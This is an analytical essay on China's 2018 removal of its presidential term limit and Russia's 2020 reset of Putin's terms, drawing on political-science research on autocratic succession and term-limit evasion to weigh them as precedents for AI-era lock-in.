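# China's 2018 Term-Limit Abolition and Russia's 2020 Term Reset as Precedents for AI-Era Lock-in

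## How rulers leave office and how they get around term limits

In March 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2020 Russia amended its constitution so that Vladimir Putin's earlier terms no longer counted toward its limit. Both changes let a sitting leader stay in office past the date when the law had required him to leave. A few writers have cited them for that reason when discussing whether AI could make a government permanent. The strength of the two cases as evidence depends on what usually happens when a ruler's time in office runs out, which political scientists have studied across many countries.

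A term limit caps how many terms, or how many consecutive terms, one person may serve in an office. It is one kind of succession constraint, which is anything that forces or prompts a change of ruler, such as a retirement norm, a designated successor or death. Autocracies have difficulty passing power on without conflict, collapse or a change of course, which is known as the succession problem. The problem is usually worst under personalist rule, where one leader, rather than a party or army, controls appointments, policy and force. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) classes Putin's Russia as personalist and adds that even personalist leaders do not rule alone but depend on a smaller and more concentrated set of backers than other autocrats do. *The autocrat's succession dilemma* (Taussig 2018) cites figures from the same two scholars showing that personalist leaders ran 23 percent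 of autocracies in the late 1980s and 40 percent thirty years later.

### What a term limit does in an autocracy

Many autocracies have term limits, and the limits have some effect, even though a dictator who controls the courts and the press might seem to have no use for a limit and no reason to respect one.

Term limits constrain rulers partly because they set a date. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* that anyone can tell when a president's time is up. They contrast this with the free-speech clause in China's constitution, which the government routinely violates without amending it. Officials can always argue that an act of censorship doesn't break a vague promise, but they can't deny that ten years have passed. Members of the elite also know that everyone else can see the date coming, so people who would never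 move against a ruler alone can expect others to join them then. The evidence for this last step is indirect. *Autocratic Elections*, an article in *World Politics*, treats elections as focal points that let scattered challengers organise around one event, and links them to a higher risk of coups and popular revolutions. The expiry of a final term should work in much the same way.

A fixed departure date also gives rivals a reason to wait. A minister who expects the top job to fall vacant in four years has little to gain from a plot that may end in prison. Without that date, rivals can reach the top only through the ruler's death, his voluntary retirement, or force. *Countering Coups*, a statistical study of dictatorships, finds that leaders with institutionalised succession rules face fewer coup attempts, because some members of the elite gain more by waiting than by plotting. It may be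 that only secure dictators can safely adopt such rules, and the study uses instrumental-variable regressions to address this possibility. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* reports that presidents in Tanzania seldom reshuffled the vice presidency, so its holder stood out as a clear and stable successor. Sékou Touré in Guinea, by contrast, faced very few constraints of any kind.

Rulers also have their own safety to consider, because giving up power in a dictatorship can mean prison, exile or death for them and their circle. Taussig credits the rules Deng Xiaoping introduced in China in the 1980s with easing that fear. The fear is reasonable, since more than half of leadership transitions in dictatorships between 1946 and 2014 were violent, according to a figure of Meng's that Lee cites in an undergraduate honours thesis. Meng (2021) explains in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that a good succession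 rule must let the incumbent leave peacefully and give the successor enough power to enter peacefully. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians comply more readily with a limit that lets them come back after a term away. Russia had such a limit, and Putin used it when he and Dmitry Medvedev exchanged offices.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik argues that institutions bind a ruler only while his allies can credibly threaten to remove him. For most dictators, those allies are the main threat. Svolik looked at authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process. Of the 303 whose exit he could classify, regime insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings only 32. In his account, the threat from allies fades when a ruler takes a little more power than they agreed to and they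 let it pass because they are unsure that a rebellion would succeed. After several rounds of this, they can no longer stop him. Formal institutions did not constrain Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, but China's two-term rule and regular committee meetings stayed in force under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, each of whom was first among equals between two evenly balanced coalitions.

If Svolik is right, the repeal of a term limit is often a sign that power has already shifted, and only partly a cause of what follows. That makes it harder to treat the Chinese and Russian changes as turning points.

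### Why rulers avoid naming an heir

A ruler who wants his work to outlast him can choose and train a successor, but doing so is dangerous. The heir needs his own power base to survive his patron's death, and he can use it to take over early. The political scientist John Herz described this "crown prince problem" in 1952, and *Last Step to the Throne* uses his term. The economist Gordon Tullock wrote in 1987 that a formal heir has a strong motive for assassinating the dictator and a fair chance of getting away with it.

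Refusing to name a successor is also risky, because followers of an ageing ruler with no heir have little reason to stay loyal when he cannot promise them anything after his death. *Successor's Dillemma* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2015) models this choice and tests the model on 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011. In its account, a dictator appoints a successor only when he is confident he could remove him again, and heirs who push too hard lower their own chances of taking office. Stalin never appointed an heir, and Mao brought down two designated successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, for allegedly trying to take over too soon.

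An heir can threaten a ruler, but *The Prince—or Better No Prince* (2017) uses a game-theoretic model to show that an appointed successor can also protect the ruler by standing in the way of every other challenger. Whether the protection outweighs the threat depends on conditions. Sharman finds in a working paper that autocracies are less likely to have a vice president when the risk of a coup is high, which suggests that rulers who already feel unsafe doubt that it does.

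Recent cases show that choosing a successor can be risky for a ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how Nursultan Nazarbayev handed Kazakhstan's presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but remained chair of the Security Council. In January 2022, amid mass protests, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful figures linked to him. Hosni Mubarak's plan to pass power in Egypt to his son, and Robert Mugabe's apparent plan to pass power in Zimbabwe to his wife, both turned members of the elite against them. Extending his own term can therefore look safer to a ruler than handing over power.

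### How presidents get past the limit

Versteeg and colleagues provide the fullest count of attempts to get around presidential term limits. They covered every country whose constitution had such a limit at any point after 2000, except some very small states and a few special cases, and recorded what happened each time an incumbent's final term was due to expire. They found 60 attempts among 234 expiries in 106 countries, and 40 of the attempts succeeded. They say that about one third of the leaders who reached the end of their term tried to get around the limit, and about half when the strongest democracies are excluded, but 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter.

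No president in the study simply ignored the constitution. Each used some legal procedure, and the table sorts the attempts by the main one.

| Strategy | What the president does | Attempts | Share of attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the constitution to drop the limit or add terms | 40 | 67% | 25 |
| Courts | Has judges interpret the limit away | 6 | 10% | 5 |
| Faithful agent | Installs a successor he can control | 6 | 10% | 2 |
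| Blank slate | Adopts a new constitution and restarts the count | 5 | 8% | 5 |
| Delayed elections | Postpones the vote, citing instability | 3 | 5% | 3 |

Rulers often evade term limits by amending the constitution because this writes the evasion into the country's highest law. But an amendment is visible and gives opponents something to organise against. Most of the failed attempts were amendments that met broad popular resistance. In Paraguay and Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the national legislature.

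Courts did far less to stop presidents from overstaying. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court succeeded, blocking a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010 after he had already won one extension. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30 percent of the successful evasions, judges helped the president stay, either by interpreting the constitution so that the limit no longer applied or by approving another way around it. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents of an overstaying president would do better to build a broad protest movement than to rely on judges.

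The two-in-three success rate counts only presidents who took concrete steps to stay. It leaves out those who wanted to stay but saw that they would lose, as Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted he had. Term limits therefore probably stop more people than the failed attempts show. A longer survey by the political scientist Kristin McKie, covering 1975 to 2018, also found that about a third of leaders at the end of their final term tried to get around the limit, but about half of those failed.

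The study is also an imperfect guide to China. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. Xi Jinping is not included because his second term had not yet expired when the dataset closed in August 2018. Putin appears in the study as the best-known success of the faithful-agent strategy, with Medvedev as the agent. His 2020 reset, which came after the study, amended the constitution and restarted the count of his terms, as in the blank-slate strategy.

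Leaders who succeed in extending their term limits tend to stay for a long time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz followed thirteen authoritarian leaders who did so between 1992 and 2009. Twelve remained for at least another decade, died in office, or both. Tunisia was the only one of these countries to become a democracy, after a revolt drove out Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali seven years into his extension. But leaders need a weak opposition and a compliant elite to win an extension, and those conditions would have favoured a long tenure anyway.

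### When an autocrat dies in office

Death is the one succession constraint that no legislature can repeal, which is why AI and life extension enter the debate about permanent rule. Observers often expect a dictator's death to open the way for change. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that it rarely does. They examined all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and they give the main figures in a summary for a general audience, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

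A year after a dictator's death, the regime was intact in 87 percent of cases, and after five years in 76 percent. When leaders left in other ways, the figures were 43 and 32 percent. Coups occurred in 6 percent of the years in which a leader died, compared with 32 percent of the years in which one left another way. Some of this gap exists because the other exits include coups and revolts, which tend to happen to regimes already in trouble. But the two scholars' explanation is still plausible. The people around a dictator when he dies are those who chose to support rather than challenge him, and their privileges depend on agreeing quickly on a replacement.

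Highly personalised dictatorships were more likely to collapse when the leader died (22 percent) than those with strong institutions (6 percent). Even so, nearly four in five survived, and a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) also puts the figure at roughly 80 percent. When a regime did fall, a new dictatorship followed in 70 percent of cases and a democracy in 30 percent, but these percentages describe only about ten countries, because 87 percent of regimes survived the 79 deaths studied.

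The 2022 article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz covers 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who were in power between 1992 and 2019. It identifies leaders by who actually held power, so Putin counts as Russia's leader even while Medvedev was president. Among personalist leaders with at least twenty years in power, 40 percent died in office, as did half of those who were also 65 or older. Protests removed 20 percent of the long-serving personalists. When leaders of any type left after two decades in power, by whatever route, democracy followed within a year in 24 percent of cases. For personalists aged 65 or older, the figure was 8 percent, which must rest on few cases.

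All these numbers measure the survival of a regime, which the two scholars define as the group in power and its rules for governing. They don't show whether a ruler's policies last. This matters for lock-in, meaning an event after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely than before, because a party can hold power for decades while its policies change completely. When Stalin died in 1953, the Communist Party kept control of the Soviet Union, so any dataset of regimes will record continuity. But within a few years Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin and relaxed the repression. Leonid Brezhnev tightened it again, and Mikhail Gorbachev later eased it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find a milder version of this pattern more widely. Repression tends to ease in the five years after a long-serving autocrat leaves office, even where authoritarian rule continues.

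Mao saw what had happened to Stalin's legacy, and Li and colleagues think he chose Liu Shaoqi as his successor early on to protect his own legacy from the same fate. The attempt failed, because although the Chinese Communist Party still governs, Deng took the economy in a direction Mao had spent years fighting. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) warns against concluding that reformers won the struggles to succeed Stalin and Mao on the merits of their ideas. Khrushchev and Deng won through intrigue and through promises that brought the army and the security services to their side.

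## How China removed its presidential term limit

Once in power, Deng tried to prevent any later leader from ruling as Mao had. Although Mao had purged him twice, Deng blamed the political system rather than Mao himself. In August 1980 he warned that "over-concentration of power is liable to give rise to arbitrary rule by individuals." In *China in Xi's "New Era"*, the political scientist Susan Shirk (2018) writes that Deng and his colleagues introduced fixed terms of office, term limits and a retirement age, moved authority from the Communist Party to government agencies, and began holding regular meetings of the party's leading bodies.

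### Deng's rules and their gaps

China's leader now holds three top posts, but Deng's generation set a formal term limit for only one of them, the presidency. Article 79 of the 1982 constitution allowed the president and vice president to "serve no more than two consecutive terms" of five years each. The party's charter has never set term limits for the other two posts, as the Congressional Research Service's *China's Communist Party Absorbs More of the State* (2018) notes.

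| Post | What the holder gets | Who fills it | Formal term limit before 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretary of the Communist Party | Leadership of the ruling party, the main source of power | The party's Central Committee, with about 200 full members | None |
| Chair of the Central Military Commission | Command of the armed forces | The Central Committee | None |
| President | The role of head of state, with little power of its own | The National People's Congress, China's legislature | Two consecutive terms |

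The limit didn't restrain Deng himself, who was never president and ruled through the military commission and his personal standing. It began to matter after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, which split the leadership. To protect the new general secretary, Jiang Zemin, from rivals, Deng let him take all three posts, with the presidency coming last, in 1993. In *After Xi*, their 2021 study of succession, Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette argue that this informally set a limit for the other two posts. If one person was supposed to hold all three posts but could be president for only ten years, he would have to give up all three after that.

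Stricter written rules limited lower officials to two terms in the same position and three at the same rank. Only customs limited the top party leaders, and some of these began as ways to remove rivals. In 1997 Jiang forced out a rival, Qiao Shi, by announcing a retirement age of 70, although Jiang was already 71. In 2002 he lowered the age to 68 and removed another rival, Li Ruihuan. Later congresses kept the age at 68. According to Shirk, Hu Jintao's advisers hoped he would write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the party charter, but he never did.

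The customs produced two peaceful handovers. Jiang gave up the party post in 2002, the presidency in 2003 and the military commission in 2004, and Shirk calls him the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or falling to a coup. Hu passed all three posts to Xi Jinping in 2012 and 2013. By then some scholars were calling orderly succession an institution of the party, but McGregor and Blanchette count only Hu's departure as a complete handover, since Jiang had kept the military post for two years after giving up the party leadership.

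### From the 2017 congress to the vote

Xi spent his first term weakening anyone who might have held him to the custom. By late 2017 his anti-corruption campaign had punished almost 1.4 million party members, including seventeen full members of the Central Committee and more than a hundred generals and admirals.

By precedent, Xi should have used the October 2017 party congress to promote a younger leader who would train for the top job. The party had picked both Hu Jintao and Xi at least five years before they took over. Two officials had looked like candidates, but investigators detained one, Sun Zhengcai, for alleged corruption shortly before the congress, and the other, Hu Chunhua, failed to win a seat on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body. Xi still enforced the retirement age of 68 on others, including his close ally Wang Qishan, who left the Standing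 Committee and became vice president five months later.

McGregor and Blanchette write that Xi had suggested dropping the presidential limit less than a month before the congress. The public learned of the plan on 25 February 2018, when state media published the Central Committee's proposal. Cai Xia, a former professor at the party's main training school, later complained that Xi had forced the change on a meeting of the committee and that "not one dared to raise this issue". On Weibo, China's version of Twitter, critics compared Xi with Yuan Shikai, the general who declared himself emperor in 1915. Censors blocked searches for Yuan's name and for phrases such as "I don't agree".

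The official reason for removing the limit was consistency. The party charter set no limit for the general secretary or the military chair, so defenders of the amendment argued that the constitution should set none for the president. An editorial in the party-controlled *Global Times* presented the change as a way to protect "unity in the three offices". But as McGregor and Blanchette point out, Xi could have achieved the same unity by adding term limits to the two party posts. The amendment also lifted the limit on the vice presidency but left those on other high offices in place.

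The legislature approved the change on 11 March 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions and 1 invalid ballot (*South China Morning Post*, *China ends presidential term limits*, 2018). The amendment deleted the words "shall serve no more than two consecutive terms" from Article 79. Other amendments passed that day wrote "Xi Jinping Thought" and the party's leadership into the constitution and set up an anti-corruption agency with power over all public employees. At the same session, the deputies re-elected Xi, the only candidate, by 2,970 votes to none. The party dominates the legislature, so these totals show its control over the deputies but little about their opinions.

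### Whether the amendment mattered

Some observers considered the change minor because the presidency has almost no power of its own. No written rule prevented Xi from staying on as general secretary and military chair after 2022 while an ally served as president. One contributor to a February 2018 debate in the online magazine ChinaFile admitted that most specialists had expected him to do that. That arrangement would have been a safer version of Putin's exchange with Medvedev, because Xi would have kept the two stronger posts.

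Xi chose to amend the constitution anyway, and the same contributor suggested two reasons. Xi may have been so strong that he could make a change he didn't need. Or the presidency may have mattered more than outsiders thought, because even a trusted ally could have used the office to challenge him. Xi had relied heavily on courts and law enforcement against his opponents, and a conflict between the constitution's president and the party's leader would have weakened that source of authority. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because both predict the same amendment.

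The opposing view is that the limit mattered because it was written down and set a date. In her ChinaFile contribution, Shirk called it the one written rule that could have blocked Xi's ambition to rule indefinitely. She noted that some people still believed after the 2017 congress that Xi had an heir in mind and was waiting to name him. The amendment ended that belief. Officials who had expected a vacancy in 2022 or 2023 no longer had a date to wait for or a shared moment to press Xi to leave.

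The argument about expectations is good, but it doesn't show that the amendment caused Xi's dominance. By March 2018 he had purged his rivals, taken the title of "core" leader and declined to promote an heir. Since he could push the change through a silent Central Committee, he could probably have stayed in charge without it. This fits Svolik's view that institutions stop binding a ruler once his allies can no longer threaten to remove him.

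Shirk places the amendment in a larger return to personalist rule after three decades of collective leadership, which she attributes partly to the design of the political system. The rules governing top leaders were unwritten, and Deng had refused to let courts or the legislature check the party. The Central Committee formally elects the general secretary, but its members owe their jobs to the leaders they are supposed to hold to account. Retired leaders might have restrained Xi, but Jiang was 91 and Hu did not interfere. Collective leadership had also disappointed many people. Under Hu, each member of the Standing Committee ran a separate policy field, corruption spread, and the Chongqing party chief Bo Xilai campaigned openly for power. When Xi took over, both the elite and the public welcomed firmer leadership.

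McGregor and Blanchette put more weight on how weak the earlier norms had been. They see the 1982 limit as only the start of a slow, incomplete and fragile process. Deng remained the most powerful person in China after he retired, and Jiang exempted himself from his own age rule. Shirk partly agrees, since she calls the post-Mao reforms a "minimal institutionalization", so they disagree only in degree. The difference still matters, because if the norms were strong, Xi showed that a determined leader can tear down well-established limits. The record favours the view that they were weak, in which case he showed only that a custom gives way easily when it has fully worked just once and nobody outside the party can enforce it.

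Shirk also thought that a reaction within the elite might reach critical mass in Xi's second term, once his wish to stay was public, but this did not happen.

### Third terms and purges

In October 2022 the Central Committee gave Xi, then 69, a third term as general secretary and chair of the Central Military Commission. It published no vote count. In March 2023 the legislature made him president for a third time by 2,952 votes to none. Czin (2025) writes in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* that the 2022 congress removed everyone who might have limited Xi's authority and filled the leadership with old associates and officials he had promoted from obscurity.

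He then began to purge the people he had promoted, most heavily in the armed forces. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) built a database of generals and lieutenant generals for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* reported that Xi had officially purged 36 of these officers since 2022. Another 65 were missing or possibly purged, judging by their absence from meetings they should have attended. Of the 47 people who were full generals in 2022 or became generals afterwards, 41 fell into one of these two groups. Xi had promoted 35 officers to that rank since 2020, and 29 of them were among the confirmed or possible purges.

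The most senior officer purged was Zhang Youxia, the first-ranking vice chair of the military commission, whose father had served alongside Xi's father in the civil war. The defence ministry announced an investigation into him in January 2026, according to the Associated Press's *China's top general under investigation in latest military purge* (2026). In August the legislature dismissed him from his state military posts, according to Caixin Global's *China removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from top military posts* (2026). The commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who became known for his work in the anti-corruption campaign.

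It is hard to know whether this shows strength or weakness. In August 2025 Czin argued that Xi's freedom to discard his protégés was a sign of strength, and that Xi would be in trouble if members of his innermost circle started to fall. Czin placed Zhang Youxia in that circle, and Zhang fell five months later. By that test Xi should be in difficulty, but there is little other sign of it. In October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military officials and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), a Spanish-language agency report on that meeting, quotes Czin and Allie Matthias as expecting a fourth term, although they warn that appointing new people cannot restore trust.

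The amendment can't have started the purges, because Xi had already removed two former vice chairs of the Central Military Commission in his first five years. But the purges do show how vulnerable senior officials are. At the Central Committee's meeting in October 2025, 37 of its 205 full members were absent, 27 of them from the military. *China's Fourth Plenum 2025* (2026), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, calls the absence rate the highest since 1978.

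### The search for a successor

Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026) confirms that the next party congress will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027. Xi will be 74. Most observers expect him to take a fourth term as general secretary, which would keep him in charge until 2032. Czin thinks the open question is whether he will name an heir. The clearest sign would be a younger civilian on the Standing Committee becoming a vice chair of the military commission. Nobody holds both posts today. The vice premier Ding Xuexiang, who is 64, is the only Standing Committee member young enough to stay on in 2027 under the customary age limit, which Xi has already passed. But the China scholar Xulio Ríos told the EFE news agency, Infobae's source, that there was no conclusive sign Ding was being groomed as heir.

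Xi may prefer to keep several possible successors under consideration. The commentator Deng Yuwen expects him to rotate officials born between about 1967 and 1975 through major provinces and cities to test their loyalty and competence, according to the Central News Agency's *Who Will Succeed Xi Jinping?* (2026). Deng Yuwen argues that if Xi means to rule until about 2037, naming one successor now would only create a second centre of power too early.

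Even an unofficial candidate for the succession can be in danger. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, whom some observers had seen as a possible successor to Xi. *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (Yang, 2026) treats Chen's fall as an example of how a dictator needs an heir but cannot tolerate one. That pattern resembles Mao's treatment of Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao. But the announcement cited only suspected violations of discipline and law, and nobody outside the leadership knows whether Chen's prospects had anything to do with the investigation.

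McGregor and Blanchette describe four ways Xi's rule might end, without ranking them by likelihood. One was a handover at the 2022 party congress, but Xi stayed in power.

A planned exit in 2027 or 2032 is still possible. Xi would need an heir loyal enough to protect him and his family from the many enemies he has made through his purges, but if he were strong enough to install such an heir, he would also be strong enough to stay. McGregor and Blanchette cite research that found 41 percent of autocrats suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 7 percent of democratic leaders. Xi could protect himself by keeping one title, either chairman of the military commission, as Jiang did, or president, which the old Article 79 would have forbidden. McGregor and Blanchette expect he would go on ruling informally in either case.

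Some analysts thought a coup or a formal challenge very unlikely without a wider crisis. Xi controls the security services, and senior officials can hardly meet or communicate unnoticed. At a party meeting, the first person to object openly couldn't know whether anyone would follow. Purges since that assessment have probably given more officers a motive to act against Xi while removing many of those best placed to do so.

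Xi could also die in office or become too ill to govern. If he died, the Central Committee would formally choose a new general secretary from the Standing Committee, though informal bargaining would settle the choice beforehand. The regime would probably survive, as most autocracies do when a leader dies of natural causes. A long illness could be more dangerous. The constitution lets the vice president take over the president's duties "when so entrusted by the president", but a president who had suffered a severe stroke could not do that. The party has published no procedure for replacing an incapacitated leader in the two posts that carry the real power. Mao and Brezhnev were both seriously ill for years before they died, and neither gave up power.

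## How Russia reset Putin's terms

Russia's term limit applied to the office with the real power, unlike China's, which applied to the weakest of Xi's three posts. The Russian president sets foreign policy, commands the armed forces and can dismiss the government. Article 81 of the 1993 constitution barred anyone from holding the presidency "for more than two consecutive terms". The word "consecutive" allowed a president to leave for one term and then come back.

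### The exchange with Medvedev

Putin won the presidency in 2000 and 2004, and the limit of two consecutive terms required him to step aside in 2008. His ally Dmitry Medvedev became president and Putin became prime minister. Medvedev had the legal power to dismiss him, but in practice Putin remained the country's leader. In his first annual address, in November 2008, Medvedev proposed lengthening the presidential term from four years to six. The amendment took effect on 31 December but didn't extend Medvedev's term. In September 2011 Medvedev proposed Putin as the next president, and Putin won in 2012 and again in 2018.

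The exchange complied with the letter of the constitution, because Medvedev held the presidency for four years. But Putin's second pair of terms would end in 2024, and he would then have to find another stand-in, change the term limit or leave office.

### From the January speech to the March amendment

On 15 January 2020 Putin proposed a package of constitutional amendments in his annual address. According to the English text published by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, he said he did not regard the rule on successive terms as "a matter of principle" but supported it. He also called for a political system that ensured the rotation of people in power. He asked for a national vote on the whole package.

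The bill Putin sent to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 20 January changed the term limit only by deleting the Russian word for "in succession". Belov, in *The Content of the 2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia*, explains that this would have barred both Putin and Medvedev from returning to the presidency after a break. Read literally, the amended article would even have required Putin to leave office at once, because it limited how many terms a person could "hold" and he was already in his fourth.

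Marina Agaltsova, a lawyer at the Russian human rights organisation Memorial, recalls that many people took the bill as a sign that Putin was preparing to leave. The bill also gave constitutional status to the State Council, until then an advisory body. Socher (2020) notes in *Farewell to the European Constitutional Tradition* that this revived speculation that Putin would chair the council after 2024 and keep ruling from there, much as Nazarbayev had tried to do in Kazakhstan.

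That expectation ended on 10 March, during the bill's second reading. Valentina Tereshkova, a Duma deputy and the first woman in space, proposed either abolishing the term limit or letting the sitting president run again once the new constitution took effect. The speaker halted the session for an hour and a half and Putin then arrived in person, according to the legal scholar Ekaterina Mishina, writing for the Institute of Modern Russia. Putin rejected abolition, saying society needed "guarantees of the regular transition of power", according to Interfax's *Putin supports resetting presidential terms count, provided that Constitutional Court gives approval*. He accepted the second option on condition that the Constitutional Court found it lawful. The Duma then adopted Tereshkova's amendment by 380 votes to 43.

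Putin defended the change by pointing to Franklin Roosevelt's four election victories and to neighbouring countries without term limits. Socher checked the second claim and found that, of the twelve neighbours he classes as presidential systems, only Azerbaijan, Belarus and China had no limit. As Mishina points out, Putin did not mention that the United States responded to Roosevelt's long presidency by adopting a two-term limit.

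Putin's condition was less of a concession than it seemed. Meduza's *The constitutionality of six terms* explains that his own bill already required the Court to review the package, although no other Russian law provided for such a review. The judges also couldn't strike out the reset alone, because rejecting any one amendment would have defeated the whole package and left the old rule in place.

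The remaining votes took three days. On 11 March the Duma passed the full bill by 383 votes to none, with 43 abstentions, and the upper house approved it by 160 to 1. The constitution required the consent of two thirds of the regional legislatures, and by 13 March all 85 had agreed. Putin signed the law on Saturday 14 March. That weekend more than 400 scholars, journalists and lawyers published an open letter warning of an unconstitutional coup. Opponents could not hold mass rallies in Moscow because the city had banned public protests on 10 March to slow the spread of the coronavirus.

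### How the reset works

The reset combined two constitutional provisions. In the translation published by the Venice Commission (2021), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, Article 81(3) now bars anyone from being president "for more than two terms", even with a break between them. Article 81(3.1) applies that limit to current and former presidents "without taking into account the number of terms" they had served, or were serving, when the amendment took effect. Russians called this "zeroing". The clause doesn't name anyone, but only Putin and Medvedev fitted its description.

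The table counts Putin's terms under the old rule, under his January bill and under the final text.

| Putin's term | Length | 1993 rule: two in a row | January bill: two in all | Final text: two in all, past terms ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 4 years | First in a row | First | Not counted |
| 2004–2008 | 4 years | Second in a row | Second | Not counted |
| 2012–2018 | 6 years | First in a new row | Third | Not counted |
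| 2018–2024 | 6 years | Second in a row | Fourth | Not counted |
| 2024–2030 | 6 years | Barred | Barred | First |
| 2030–2036 | 6 years | Allowed after a break | Barred | Second |

Under the final text, Putin could run in 2024 and 2030 and stay in office until 2036, when he will be 83. Partlett calculates in *Russia's Unconstitutional Zeroing Amendment* that Putin would then have been president for 32 of 36 years.

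The old rule would have kept Putin out of the presidency from 2024 to 2030 and then let him return. The reset spared him from having to trust a stand-in like Dmitry Medvedev for six years, at an age when he might not have come back. The new text is stricter in one respect, because it sets a final date of 2036, while the old one would have let him alternate with allies indefinitely.

### The Court's ruling and its critics

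The Constitutional Court approved the whole package on 16 March, two days after Putin's request, in a 52-page ruling. On the reset, the judges said that a democratic state under the rule of law normally needs fairly strict limits on a president's time in office, but that the people also have a right to elect whomever they think worthiest. They held that lawmakers could consider circumstances, including "the degree of threat to the state and society", when balancing these principles. They also reasoned that permission to run did not guarantee victory. According to Dmitriev's *52 pages for 12 more years*, they added that Russia's competitive party system and independent courts would protect democracy.

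The argument that voters should be free to re-elect a president applies to any popular president at the end of any term, so it is an argument against having a term limit. Yet the same package of amendments made the limit stricter for every future president.

The judges also had to deal with the Court's own 1998 ruling that Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, could not serve a third term, even though his first had begun before the 1993 constitution existed. According to Khramova and Troitskaya in *The Ashes of Constitutionalism*, the Court distinguished the two cases on the grounds that the new limit was stricter, that the amendment expressly exempted earlier terms while the 1993 text had not, and that the 1998 decision had not linked the counting of terms to the constitution's basic principles. The argument from the express exemption is reasonable, but it only shows that the Yeltsin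 case didn't settle the matter. The judges still had to explain why such an exemption was compatible with those principles.

Partlett argues that the reset was unconstitutional. Parliament cannot amend the constitution's first chapter, which guarantees a republican form of government, the separation of powers and the sovereignty of the people. The Constitutional Court had held in 2002 that republican government rests on the rotation of power. Partlett also cites the Colombian ruling against Uribe, which held that a third term would upset the balance between the president and the institutions meant to check him. Partlett concludes that a change this large amounted to a new constitution and required a special constitutional assembly. Khramova and Troitskaya add that the judges claimed to defer to the people but in fact deferred to the lawmakers who had drafted the amendment.

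The Venice Commission reached a similar conclusion in an interim opinion in March 2021. *Examining the legitimacy and legality of the ad hominem term-limit waiver* (Omtzigt, 2023), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, quotes the opinion at length. The commission called the clause an amendment for two specific people and said that any extension of a president's time in office should benefit only future presidents. It also found that the Court's review and the national vote had no legal effect, because the constitution required the amendments to take effect once parliament and the regions had approved them.

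Russian officials replied that counting earlier terms would apply the new limit retroactively. They said the package justified restarting the count because it moved power from the president to parliament, and they pointed to long-serving leaders elsewhere, such as Angela Merkel. The comparison with Merkel is weak because a parliament can remove a chancellor at any time. The retroactivity argument is also weak because the old rule would also have barred Putin in 2024.

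Few people expected the Court to refuse. Putin had appointed 11 of its 15 judges. Grigoriev (2021), in *What Changes for the Constitutional Court with the New Russian Constitution?*, describes how the Kremlin had gained influence over the Court during the previous decade. In 2009 the power to choose the Court's chair passed from the judges to the president, subject to the upper house's approval. A 2010 reform exempted the chair from the retirement age of 70, so the incumbent, Valery Zorkin, could stay on but depended on the president for reappointment. A judge who had publicly criticised the country's authoritarian turn had to resign the same year.

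### The national vote and the evidence of fraud

Putin postponed the national vote from 22 April because of the pandemic, and it ran from 25 June to 1 July. Voters cast a single yes-or-no vote on 206 amendments, which included regular pension increases and a reference to marriage as a union between a man and a woman. Officially, 78.6 percent voted yes on a turnout of 67.9 percent. A survey taken just after the vote indicates that the amendments other than the term reset drew in people beyond Putin's core supporters.

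The organisers held the vote under special rules that did not give opponents airtime or require state bodies to stay neutral. Russia's referendum law would have done both, as Omtzigt's report notes. By the official count, almost 60 million people, four fifths of all who voted, did so before the main day, according to Riddle's *Where was the people's will in Russia's referendum?*. Observers could hardly monitor a week of voting at makeshift stations in streets and courtyards.

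Statisticians found signs of fraud in the results from individual polling stations. *Suspect peaks in Russia's "referendum" results* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenitchnikov, 2020) tested whether too many stations reported whole-number percentages. Stations report numbers of ballots, not percentages, so a station with 1,020 ballots shows exactly 85.0 percent only if it reports 867 yes votes. The researchers used simulations to estimate how many stations would hit a whole number by chance. Among 96,765 stations, they found 3,670 more with whole-number percentages than expected, a record for federal votes under Putin. In the town of Klintsy, odd-numbered stations all reported a turnout of 90.0 percent and even-numbered ones 91.0 percent.

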